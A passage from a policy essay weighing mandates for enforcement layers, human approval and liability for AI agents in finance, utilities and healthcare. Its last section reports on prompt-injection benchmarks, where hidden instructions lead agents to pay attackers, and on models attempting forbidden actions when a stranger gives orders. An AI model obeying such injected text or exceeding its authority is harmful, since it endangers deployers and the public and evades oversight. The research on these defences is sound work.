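In the comments, Remy Wehrung objected that the more fundamental question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. He added that regulators don't oversee banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post, replied that banks do score every transaction for risk in real time and pass only a small fraction to people. He also argued that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders must take the deployer's word that the permissions were justified. The reply about banks is convincing, but Wehrung has a point about permissions. If an agent doesn't need to delete data, removing that permission is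 simpler and safer than checking every deletion.

### Who should control the check

Suppose the accounts team at a bank runs an agent that pays suppliers, and the same team sets the payment limit that the enforcement layer applies. Whenever the layer holds up a genuine invoice, a supplier complains and someone on the team has to deal with it. A fraud that a stricter limit would have stopped may not occur for years. The team therefore has reason to raise the limit far more often than to lower it.

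*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), which proposes controls for AI in regulated finance, similarly argues that assurance gained in training "does not survive deployment incentives". It would require formal approval for upgrades to an agent, with independent evidence for material ones. It also would not let a low score on other risks offset an agent's access to payments or ability to take irreversible actions. The worry about incentives is plausible, but the argument would be much stronger with evidence that teams do loosen their checks.

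A mandate could take one of three forms, each more demanding than the last:

- **A layer.** The deployer must have one but decides who designs and controls it. The accounts team could set its own limits.
- **An independent layer.** The agent must be unable to alter the layer, and the two must not fail for the same reasons. People outside the accounts team, perhaps in the bank's risk department, must control the rules.
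- **A layer from a third party.** The bank must obtain it from an outside supplier.

The argument about the accounts team supports an independent layer, but not a requirement to buy one from outside, because the risk department could run it. But the risk department belongs to the same bank, and the bank as a whole has too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. An outside supplier might not solve this either, because the bank would be paying it and could switch to a more lenient one. A regulator could address the problem more directly by setting minimum limits or inspecting the layer.

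Das asks for technical independence but doesn't require an outside supplier. He says an AI model should not be the only judge of a rule that protects against that model's failure.

### Competition

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument about competition. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of checking the result falls much more slowly because it depends on scarce human time. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A firm that deploys agents on such tasks without verification keeps the gains while society carries much of the risk, and careful firms may lose out to reckless ones. The paper also warns against using AI to verify AI, because the two systems may share blind spots and create false confidence.

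If every competitor had to install a layer, none would lose business by doing so. A layer with fixed rules would also save human time, because people would review only the actions it held. Catalini and colleagues recommend other measures: liability rules that make firms pay for rare but extreme losses, and public investment in verification tools.

HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, a security trade press article, lists competitive pressure among the reasons essential sectors are adopting AI so quickly. But a water company often has no local rival, and its customers can't leave if its agents are slow. It may face pressure to cut costs instead, which its price regulator could address by letting it recover the cost of the layer. Competition is a more serious concern for banks and brokers. Of the two economic arguments, the one about outsiders is therefore strongest for utilities and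 the one about competition is strongest for finance.

### What the proponents want

Most of these proposals do not call for a general mandate. Das describes an architecture, not a law, and does not claim that using it would satisfy the AI Act. He would reserve it for high-stakes uses such as defence, critical infrastructure and satellites, because he considers it too costly and rigid to justify elsewhere. Deployers could begin with one kind of action, such as releasing payments, and put a gateway in front of the existing system without rewriting it.

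Utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues fear that AI will repeat this pattern, and they want federal and state government, businesses and non-governmental bodies to put remedies in place before it becomes too costly to reverse course. Their argument is for making AI in infrastructure more resilient in general, so it would support several measures besides an enforcement layer.

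Others would put the control at a different point:

- *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes a gate that a high-risk system must pass before it enters service, much as an aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. Such a gate would not check individual actions.
- Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose four modes of human oversight for AI in critical infrastructure, chosen according to the complexity of the task, the risk and the severity of the consequences.
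- The Payne Institute's *Managing the AI Future* would use public contracts to require a log of decisions, a way for named people to pause or reverse them, and a plan for running the system when data or connections fail.

Some of the people calling for more control have a commercial interest in it. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) urges industrial companies to improve their security monitoring and AI governance. He runs Dragos, which sells industrial security products. Kaptein and colleagues have a similar interest through Kyvvu. *From Code to Concrete* lists Kolasky as a senior vice president at Exiger, which sells software for managing supply-chain risk. Das has published a free demonstration of his design, and Vaara, the tool recommended in the Futurium post, is open source. The economic arguments don't depend on trusting any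 of them, but a buyer or regulator should be more careful with a seller's estimates of what a layer costs and prevents.

### Existing duties of care

The most direct objection is that the law already requires an enforcement layer wherever one makes sense. Organisations generally owe reasonable care to the people they might harm. A water company can be sued for a flood its agent causes if a prudent company would have limited what the agent could do to the pumps. In finance, *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* cites the 2026 oversight report of FINRA, which supervises American brokers. The report holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences and recommends guardrails on what agents can do. If so, a separate mandate would add paperwork and force a layer on deployers who had found a better safeguard.

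Proponents can reply that a duty of care works only if someone can trace the harm to its cause. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no liability rule can work without a record that links each decision to the action that followed. A flooded household can't easily prove that an agent opened a valve without good reason if the company never recorded why. This is a good reason to require records, but a company can keep records without blocking any of the agent's actions.

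*Agents of Chaos* (2026) also notes that courts have no established doctrine for the failures of autonomous agents. The main theories it reviews, product liability and unjust enrichment, target companies that develop AI applications. Courts can still apply ordinary negligence to a deployer, but until they decide some cases, a hospital can't be sure what reasonable care with an agent involves. If few hospitals use an enforcement layer, a hospital without one can also argue that it followed common practice.

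More liability does not always lead to more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the companies that build on its model. Making the provider liable for accidents has the direct effect of increasing investment in safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less to invest. The costs involved determine which effect is larger. The provider may also pass its liability on to the other companies by charging higher fees.

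The best reply is that liability comes too late for some harms. Damages can't bring back a patient who died of an overdose, and a small water company may be unable to pay for flooding a town. It makes sense to require the precaution in advance for harms like these, though the existing duty may well be enough for a duplicate payment that a bank can recover from its supplier.

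## The case for leaving the choice of safeguard to deployers

Many opponents of a mandate agree that agents need firm limits, and some recommend an enforcement layer. They object to a prescriptive rule, a law that names the safeguard a deployer must install. Some would accept a performance rule, which sets a required result and lets deployers choose how to achieve it. Others want no new rule and would rely on liability, insurance and voluntary standards.

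Responses to a US government consultation show that people can favour an enforcement layer and still oppose a law requiring it. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked how to secure AI agents. More than 930 organisations and individuals replied, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) summarised the main responses for the Technology Policy Institute in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Several respondents, including the AI company Perplexity and the security firm CrowdStrike, argued that agents need at least one enforcement layer with fixed rules outside the model. Trade associations asked for voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, wants the outside layer but also welcomed CAISI's plan for voluntary guidelines (Frontier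 Model Forum, 2026).

### Why the law should not name the safeguard

One argument is that agents change faster than rules do. TechNet (2026), an association of American technology executives, warned that rigid or early rules could lock in today's security methods before anyone knows which work best. For example, a law requiring a gateway to check every tool call might suit today's agents but not agents that mostly write and run their own programs.

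Official texts can be slow to change. American regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of banks' models only in April 2026, according to a letter from the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026). The new version excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". But the 2011 text was guidance rather than a detailed rule, which suggests that a text can become outdated even if it lets firms choose their methods.

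The right safeguard also depends on the setting. At an electricity substation, the best protection may be to let the agent read measurements but not connect it to the switches, so an enforcement layer would have nothing to check. A bank may do better with limits inside its payment system. On a hospital ward, a pharmacist may catch a drug that is wrong for the patient even though its dose is within the maximum limit. A mandate could allow for some of these differences by exempting agents that can only read data.

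The two banking groups give a similar example from network security. They write that dividing a large network into many small segments is a valuable control, but that it takes a lot of resources and can accidentally leave gaps or cause outages. They want regulators to state the goal, which is to stop an intruder from moving through the network.

Opponents also worry that deployers would cut other security spending to pay for the layer. The banking groups argue that inflexible AI checklists would "divert risk management resources away from critical areas". A hospital required to install a layer might postpone replacing old software that criminals already know how to attack, because inspectors would look for the layer. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025) reports that nearly 40% of hospitals have negative margins, so many would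 face this trade-off.

Three further objections come up whenever a law names a safeguard:

- **Lock-in.** Suppliers that already sell the required design gain customers who cannot easily leave. Wallsten and Oh Lam see this risk in "any mandated enforcement layer", although they think the market for agent tools is still too fragmented for one firm to write the rules.
- **False assurance.** Confidence in a safeguard can exceed the protection it gives. Managers who see a certified layer may give an agent permissions they would otherwise have refused. TechNet expects many of the worst failures to come from steps that are "individually benign but collectively harmful", which a layer that judges each step separately would let through.
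- **Compliance theatre.** This is work that satisfies an auditor without reducing risk. A bank could set its payment limit so high that the layer never blocked anything, and still pass an inspection that checked only whether it had a layer.

Deployers could game a performance rule too, for instance by choosing easy tests.

### Performance rules

Under a performance rule, a regulator might start by requiring that a bank's agent never pay an unapproved account, then decide how to measure failures and how many to tolerate. The bank would choose its safeguards, test them and report the results. The regulator would inspect the evidence and could tighten the target as methods improved.

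TechNet suggests several aims for agents: preventing unauthorised use of tools, limiting access to what a task requires, keeping records that others can audit, and being able to undo actions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) likewise wants government to define "what safety outcomes are required" and let industry decide how to build agents. Both groups cite aviation, where TechNet says American regulators moved from uniform waivers to standards based on an operation's risk and demonstrated safety.

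The comparison is weaker than it looks because a performance rule needs a reliable way to measure performance, and CCIA itself describes evaluation methods for agents as "in their infancy". According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Princeton researchers told NIST that critical infrastructure needs agents that are 99.9% to 99.999% reliable. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in N actions, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure. That is about 3,000 trials for 99.9% reliability and 300,000 for 99.999%, and all of them must resemble real use. A significant change to the model could make the results outdated.

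A fixed limit is much easier to test than an agent's overall behaviour. An inspector can submit a payment above the limit, such as €18,000, and see whether the enforcement layer holds it. Defenders of performance rules can reply that this shows only that the layer works, not that it prevents much harm. They are right, but a regulator still learns more from this test than it can readily learn about the agent's behaviour as a whole.

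The two kinds of rule may lead to similar results, because unauthorised tool use is hard to prevent without something that checks tool calls. CCIA accepts lists of pre-approved actions and human confirmation for consequential ones, and the banking groups include "runtime enforcement controls" among the measures suited to riskier agents. A strict performance rule would probably lead many banks to adopt an enforcement layer, but a power company could still meet it by giving its agent no access to the switches.

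### Liability

Liability lets deployers choose their own safeguards and makes them pay for the harm if they choose badly. The water company in the earlier example would not buy a €30,000 layer, because the layer would save it only €10,000 a year and its customers €40,000. If the company had to compensate customers in full, the layer would save it the whole €50,000 and be worth buying. If another safeguard did the same job for €15,000, the company would buy that instead, whereas a law requiring the layer would make it spend twice as much.

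This works only if the company can pay and customers can prove their losses. If a breach would cost customers €4 million but the company could pay only €1 million before going bankrupt, the layer would save the company €20,000 a year, which is less than the layer costs. The saving would be the same if the company could pay in full but customers could prove only a quarter of their losses.

Proof is hard without good records of what an agent did, and responsibility is often divided. The banking groups say banks know little about how their AI suppliers design and train models, and even less about those suppliers' own suppliers. A bank and a developer could therefore blame each other for the same bad payment.

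Legislators could deal with these problems by requiring deployers to carry insurance and keep logs, and by presuming that a deployer without logs was at fault. These would also be mandates, but they would let deployers choose their safeguards. The European Commission proposed a similar approach in its AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system caused their harm. The Commission later withdrew the proposal.

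The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even without negligence. It mainly gives victims a claim against the developer. If a hospital bought an agent with no defects and then set the wrong dose limit, an injured patient would normally have to rely on national negligence law.

Unclear liability can also discourage the deployment of useful agents without making other agents safer. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* lists ambiguity about who is liable among the main barriers to using AI in clinical care.

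### Insurance

Insurance can partly solve the problem of a deployer that cannot pay for the harm its agent causes. The insurer compensates the victims, and it has reason to inspect the deployer's safeguards and charge more if they are weak. A hospital, for example, could then compare the price of an enforcement layer with the discount it would earn on its premium.

To set that discount, the insurer needs to know how often agents cause losses and how large those losses are. Even the categories for recording incidents are unsettled. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) explains that in May 2026 NIST was still using working definitions, which separated attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. If a forged invoice tricks an agent into making a payment, that is probably an attack, but if the agent misreads a genuine invoice, that is a malfunction.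 Insurers that recorded such cases differently could not easily pool their data.

Few claims would not help an insurer much either. Suppose it covers 200 similar hospitals for a year and receives no claims. By the arithmetic used for the reliability tests, the true claim rate could still be as high as 1.5% a year. If a typical claim would be €5 million, the expected annual cost per hospital could range from almost nothing to €75,000.

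Insurers could offer low coverage limits at first and require certain safeguards before they provide cover. This would be a prescriptive rule set by a private company, but the insurer could revise it at each renewal, and a deployer that disagreed could look for another insurer.

Some insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026) refers to a "wave" of insurance exclusions. The Box Commons has a commercial interest because it builds credentials for AI agents, so this is weak evidence of how common exclusions are. Where exclusions apply, a large bank has more reason to be careful because it must bear its own losses, but a small utility may go bankrupt and leave its customers uncompensated.

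### Voluntary standards

The US government has so far chosen voluntary standards for agents. CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 and announced listening sessions on barriers to adoption in finance and other sectors, according to the law firm Pillsbury. NIST (2026) said the responses to its consultation would inform voluntary guidelines.

Banks support this approach. The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary and technology-neutral (*ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). They wanted practical examples that would help banks meet their legal obligations "without prescribing a single implementation approach". In electricity, the research organisation EPRI is developing an open-source toolkit to help utilities assess whether an AI system is ready for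 grid operations, according to T&D World.

Careless deployers can ignore a voluntary standard. Wallsten and Oh Lam answer that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect". Courts are likely to treat a NIST standard as a benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may demand it. If the standard recommended an enforcement layer, a bank without one would find it harder to show after a large loss that it had taken reasonable care. This pressure gives the standard some force, but it also weakens the argument that a voluntary standard is flexible, because deployers could end up locked in to one design without any legislature having weighed the drawbacks.

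### The dispute over hospital security rules

American hospitals are already having much the same argument about computer security in general. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has proposed the first major changes since 2013 to the Security Rule, which governs how healthcare organisations protect electronic patient data under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. Critics say the changes could cost billions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Providers Fret Over Cost of Cybersecurity in Privacy Rule* (2026).

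HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on its proposed overhaul of the HIPAA security rule, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. In December 2025, more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations asked HHS to withdraw the proposal. In their letter, quoted by the HIPAA Journal, they called the provisions "crushing and unprecedented" and proposed that HHS work out practical standards with the industry instead.

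Hospitals object to performance rules, which set a result and leave the means open, as well as to prescriptive ones. One contested provision would require them to restore systems and data within 72 hours of a security incident. The American Hospital Association calls this technically infeasible and warns that hospitals under time pressure might reconnect systems before fully assessing the threat. It wants the proposed requirements to be voluntary and says most of the risk comes from other companies' technology.

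Software suppliers have the opposite complaint, that other parts of the proposal are too vague. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), the EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, objects to requirements that refer to outside standards without naming them. One would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards". Such wording can keep up with new technology, but suppliers have to guess which standard an inspector will apply.

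The American Hospital Association does support a prescriptive rule for coverage denials. It wants government action to ensure that a clinician independently reviews any recommendation to deny a patient coverage, whether or not AI produced it. The burden of that rule would fall on health insurers, so the association's position on security seems to depend at least as much on who would pay as on how the rule is written.

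HHS has since moved the proposal to its long-term agenda, with final action expected in July 2027. The law firm Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) explains that this date is a planning estimate and that the existing rule still applies.

Congress may act sooner. The Senate has passed a bill that would make HHS require minimum safeguards such as multifactor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password (Greig, 2026, *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare*). A separate bill would combine stricter standards with $1.3 billion to help hospitals meet them (Muoio, 2026, *Democratic senators reintroduce bill outlining stiffer cybersecurity standards, $1.3B hospital implementation assistance*). Federal money would partly address hospitals' objection that they cannot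 afford new safeguards, though it would not make a 72-hour deadline any more feasible.

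## The case for human approval or for keeping agents out

Some people think an automated enforcement layer is too weak a safeguard for critical systems, whoever decides to install it. Some of them want a person to approve each consequential action before it takes effect, while others want to keep agents away from the controls altogether. Official texts give some support to both positions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks.

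Both groups can point out that a fixed rule covers only the dangers its writers thought of. A water company's enforcement layer might limit the pressure in a main but have no rule about opening two valves in the wrong order. An experienced engineer who saw the request might notice the mistake, though those who favour keeping agents out doubt that the engineer would do so reliably enough.

Mandatory approval doesn't really replace an enforcement layer, because something has to hold the action until the person decides.

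### California's SB 833

California came close to legally requiring human approval with SB 833. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025 as a single sentence declaring an intent to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure without human oversight. Amendments then turned that intent into specific duties.

The bill covered only state agencies that operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure. A privately owned power company, bank or hospital would have had no duties under it. Each agency would have had to have a person monitor its AI in real time and approve any plan or action the AI proposed before it was carried out. At least one employee would have had to run this oversight, and to take training and assess the system each year.

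The exception was broad. If the oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency would review the system's actions periodically instead. An earlier version had exempted only existing systems, and only where pausing for approval would destabilise them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis of the bill, defends the looser wording as necessary flexibility. Some flexibility was clearly needed, since the state uses AI to adjust traffic signals to live traffic, and nobody could approve every change. But the bill did not define "substantially disruptive", and it left the decision to the agency's own staff.

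Sen. Jerry McNerney said his bill to ensure human oversight of AI would keep AI "a tool controlled by humans". According to his press release, *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, it would have been the first such law in the nation. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, argued that a serious incident would cost far more than the oversight, and that trial and error "is not an option with critical infrastructure". This is a good argument for spending money on prevention, but it assumes that the people approving actions would catch the dangerous ones.

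TechNet led the opposition, along with other business groups. Its published objections were to a different part of the bill, which would have required any entity whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure, including private companies, to report harmful AI incidents, the most urgent within four hours. TechNet argued that the state might not be able to protect confidential information in the reports, that it was unclear who had to report, and that companies would be rushing to file reports when they should be dealing with the incident. McNerney agreed to remove the reporting rules in July 2025, and the committee thought this had probably met the opponents' main concern. The bill never made human approval mandatory for private companies, so the dispute is weak evidence of how they would react to such a requirement.

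The Senate passed the bill 37–0 on 3 June 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15–0 in July. It then went to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, which examines what bills would cost the state. The committee's *SB 833* (2025) estimates that compliance might cost agencies a total of tens of millions of dollars a year. The Office of Emergency Services alone expected to need six full-time staff and about $4.6 million in the first year.

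The committee postponed its decision in August 2025. It held the bill on 13 August 2026, six weeks after the deadline for agencies to have their oversight in place. This is the last action in the legislative history on CalMatters' *SB 833* page, and the 2025–2026 session has ended, so the bill is dead. The history doesn't include a reason, but cost probably played a part. A related bill, SB 1248, would have barred state employees from using automated systems as the sole basis for decisions. It also died in the appropriations process, in May 2026.

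### The survey that found no high-risk systems

SB 833 would have relied on agencies to recognise which of their systems it covered. California's experience with an earlier law suggests that they can fail to do this. Since 2023, state law has required the California Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems". For the first one, the department asked 204 state bodies and received 198 answers, none of which reported a high-risk system, according to its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

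This was plainly wrong. Johnson notes in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the state's prison system had scored prisoners' risk of reoffending with a program called COMPAS for at least a decade. The employment department had used fraud-detection software that paused benefits for 600,000 people at the end of 2020. For the next inventory, the technology department interviewed the agencies that reported high-risk systems. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use, including COMPAS. Six other agencies, including the transport department, reported systems but later decided that those systems did not meet the definition.

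The Assembly's privacy committee found the inventory's original count of zero hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in agencies that run infrastructure. But the inventory covers decisions about people, such as whether someone gets housing, credit or health care, so an agency could correctly leave out software that controls traffic signals or pumps. The count is therefore poor evidence of hidden AI in infrastructure, though it does show how much an inventory can miss if nobody questions the answers. Under SB 833, the same staff would have decided whether approval was too disruptive and written the yearly assessment of the agency's compliance.

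### Keeping agents off the power grid

Tom Alrich, who blogs about the security rules for the North American power grid, argues for keeping AI agents out of grid systems in *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, a February 2026 post on Energy Central. He was responding to grid security specialists who wanted to change the rules so that AI could work with the systems that run the bulk electric system (the large power plants, the long-distance lines and their control centres). He feared this would give agents the same access as vetted and trained employees.

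Alrich would accept a risky technology if users could assess the risk before deploying it and the supplier fixed serious faults, or at least disclosed those it couldn't fix. He thinks language models fail both conditions. Nobody can work out what a language model will do in every situation by reading it, as a person could with the if-then rules of an old-fashioned expert system. For the same reason, a supplier can suppress a particular fault but can't be sure that it won't return in a slightly different form. He says the grid needs "100% certainty" and concludes that an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid.

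The premise about auditing is largely right, but the one about certainty is much weaker. Circuit breakers fail and human operators make mistakes, and grid operators plan for both. Alrich accepts email, which criminals regularly use to break into companies, provided the company has adequate defences. If defences can make email acceptable, he needs to explain why they could never do the same for an agent.

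An enforcement layer with fixed rules is such a defence, and engineers can audit it even if they can't audit the agent. Alrich's example is an agent that can disconnect a power line in an emergency and might one day invent an emergency. A layer could refuse the command unless separate sensors also showed a fault. If every command the layer allows is safe, nobody needs to understand why the agent chose one over another. His premises therefore don't rule out an agent limited to settings that engineers have already found safe in any order.

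Few grid controls are that simple, because whether it is safe to disconnect one line depends on how much power the others are carrying. Steps that are each safe can also add up to a harmful result, as with the builder's split invoice. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. It can catch an agent that tries to send raw invoices to an auditor who should receive only summary totals. The monitor detected 89% of 120 violations, which is useful in an office but far below what Alrich demands.

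A layer also can't make an agent take a needed action, such as disconnecting a line that is on fire. Alrich's argument is strongest for tasks like this, where doing nothing is dangerous, and for controls whose safe settings nobody can specify in advance. In both cases, it would rule out even an agent behind a strict layer, unless conventional equipment could take over.

Alrich does not object to a language model advising an authorised operator, who then decides. He thinks operators who would blindly follow its advice are a sign of a bigger problem in the industry. So his position, like the case for mandatory approval, depends on people catching the AI's mistakes.

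### How well people catch bad requests

The largest test comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

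This decline is known as approval fatigue. People who see request after request for harmless actions stop reading them. Anthropic also reports that its customers approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the requests are for safe commands. The experiment is better evidence, but the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing the requests with an automated check.

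In two smaller studies, people did better but still approved many requests they should have questioned. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 who had to approve or deny each action approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the task, or 40%. Many of these were fairly mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and some participants may have liked the idea.

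In practice, people also switch approval requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear (some cases involved both). Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, researchers also expect attackers to wear reviewers down deliberately. More hopefully, it reports that experienced users approve more automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

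None of the volunteers were trained control-room operators or payments staff who could lose their jobs over a mistake. Such staff would probably be more careful, and their employer could stop them from turning approval off. But they would see far more requests than the volunteers did, and hospital staff, who are also trained and accountable, override many automated alerts.

Speed also limits human approval. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took between 16 and 39 seconds, depending on how much information the prompt gave. If a bank's agent paid 10,000 invoices a day and each approval took half a minute, the bank would need more than ten people doing nothing else. It could hire them, since invoices can wait. But a faulty power line may have to be disconnected within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for any number of reviewers. SB 833 needed its exception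 for this reason, but the exception would have freed the fastest systems from approval, including some where a mistake does the most damage before anyone can react.

### Approving fewer actions

Defenders of human approval can reply that these results count only against asking a person to approve every action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an alternative in which fixed rules decide most actions, based on how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them, and a person decides only the rest. If the bank's rules sent only 200 of its 10,000 payments to a person, reviewing them for half a minute each would take less than two hours a day, and the bank could spend much longer on each one.

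There is some evidence that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's customers reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. They may reject many plans because they want the work done differently rather than because they spotted a danger, but they do appear to read them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

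Better approval prompts also seem to help. When Hossain and colleagues showed reviewers the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps, reviewers approved 24% of unsafe requests instead of 55%. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since the same facts in a plain chronological log lowered the figure to 33%. The difference between 33% and 24% could be due to chance. Reviewers who saw more information also turned down slightly more legitimate requests.

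Yan's results are less encouraging. One group set standing rules for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, yet the group approved 67% of the out-of-task actions it was asked about. Fewer requests did not make people more careful, although the comparison with the 40% above is imperfect because people who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see those requests. To avoid the same result, a bank would have to settle most cases in its rules instead of leaving them all to an employee.

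Even then, the employee may miss some of the dangerous requests that remain. A deployer could test this by copying Anthropic's method and occasionally adding a harmless test request, such as a payment to a fake supplier, to the queue. A law that required human approval could also require deployers to report the results, and an inspector would learn much more from them than from a log of approvals.

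## Do enforcement layers prevent harm by agents?

A law requiring enforcement layers makes sense only if the layers stop harm that would otherwise happen, without stopping too much useful work. Proponents of a mandate assume that layers work well enough to justify requiring them, some opponents expect them to create false assurance, and people such as Alrich doubt that any layer is good enough for the power grid. Since early 2025, researchers have tested many layers on benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. The layers usually stopped most harmful actions, but few of the tasks resembled work at a utility, bank or hospital.

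### Four designs and their results

Many of the tests use prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, contains 97 everyday tasks involving office work, team messaging, banking and travel. An attack succeeds if the agent follows the hidden instructions, for example by sending money to the attacker.

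*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer that checks the name and details of every tool call against a list of rules. A language model writes the rules for each task from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A fixed program checks whether each change would only narrow the rules, in which case it takes effect at once, or widen them, in which case it needs approval. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 6% of changes needed approval. The main tests imitated a careless user by approving every change automatically, and a few attacks got through. No attacks got through when a careful person reviewed the rules instead.

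CaMeL, another design, separates planning from reading. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Instructions hidden in that text can therefore distort a summary, but they can't add a payment to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. The tests left out CaMeL's optional policy checks, so the results measure only the effect of fixing the plan in advance.

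The design closest to the bank example is the gateway in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026). It runs on a separate machine, verifies which user the agent is working for, and checks each action against rules the agent cannot read or change. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, the main rule was a list of known payees.

*AgentSpec* (2025) deals with dangerous requests instead of hidden ones. Its rules can stop an agent, ask the user or substitute a safer action. In one test, an agent controlling a household robot was told to do things such as fill a mug with water and pour it onto a laptop. A rule let the robot pour only onto items listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants.

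| Study | Test | Harm without the layer | Harm with it | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Shi and colleagues | ASB, a second injection benchmark, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | AgentDojo adapted for several agents, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | Down 21.6 points on a separate industrial benchmark |
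| Kodathala | AgentDojo banking, Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | From 100% to 80% |
| *AgentSpec* | Household robot | 0% to 79%, depending on the hazard | 0% | From 59% to 54% |

The choice between well-designed enforcement layers may not matter much. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with a rival layer on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no attack succeeded against either. Under attack, agents completed about 60% of the banking tasks with Progent and 59% with the rival.

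Newer models resist many of these attacks without an enforcement layer. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack, and only 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5. On such tests, a layer can prevent little additional harm but still interferes with legitimate work. These results are weak evidence that layers have become unnecessary. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too easy, since stronger attacks that adapt to the target have worked against every leading model in a large trial.

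Kodathala also got less reassuring results with a different set of attacks, eight scenarios adapted from recorded agent failures. In some, for example, someone other than the owner gives the agent orders. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted the dangerous action at least once in four of the eight scenarios. The gateway blocked every attempt by the 15 models he tested. He admits this was bound to happen, because the rules denied those actions to anyone but the owner. Still, a deployer with such a gateway depends much less on having picked the right model.

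### Lost work and delay

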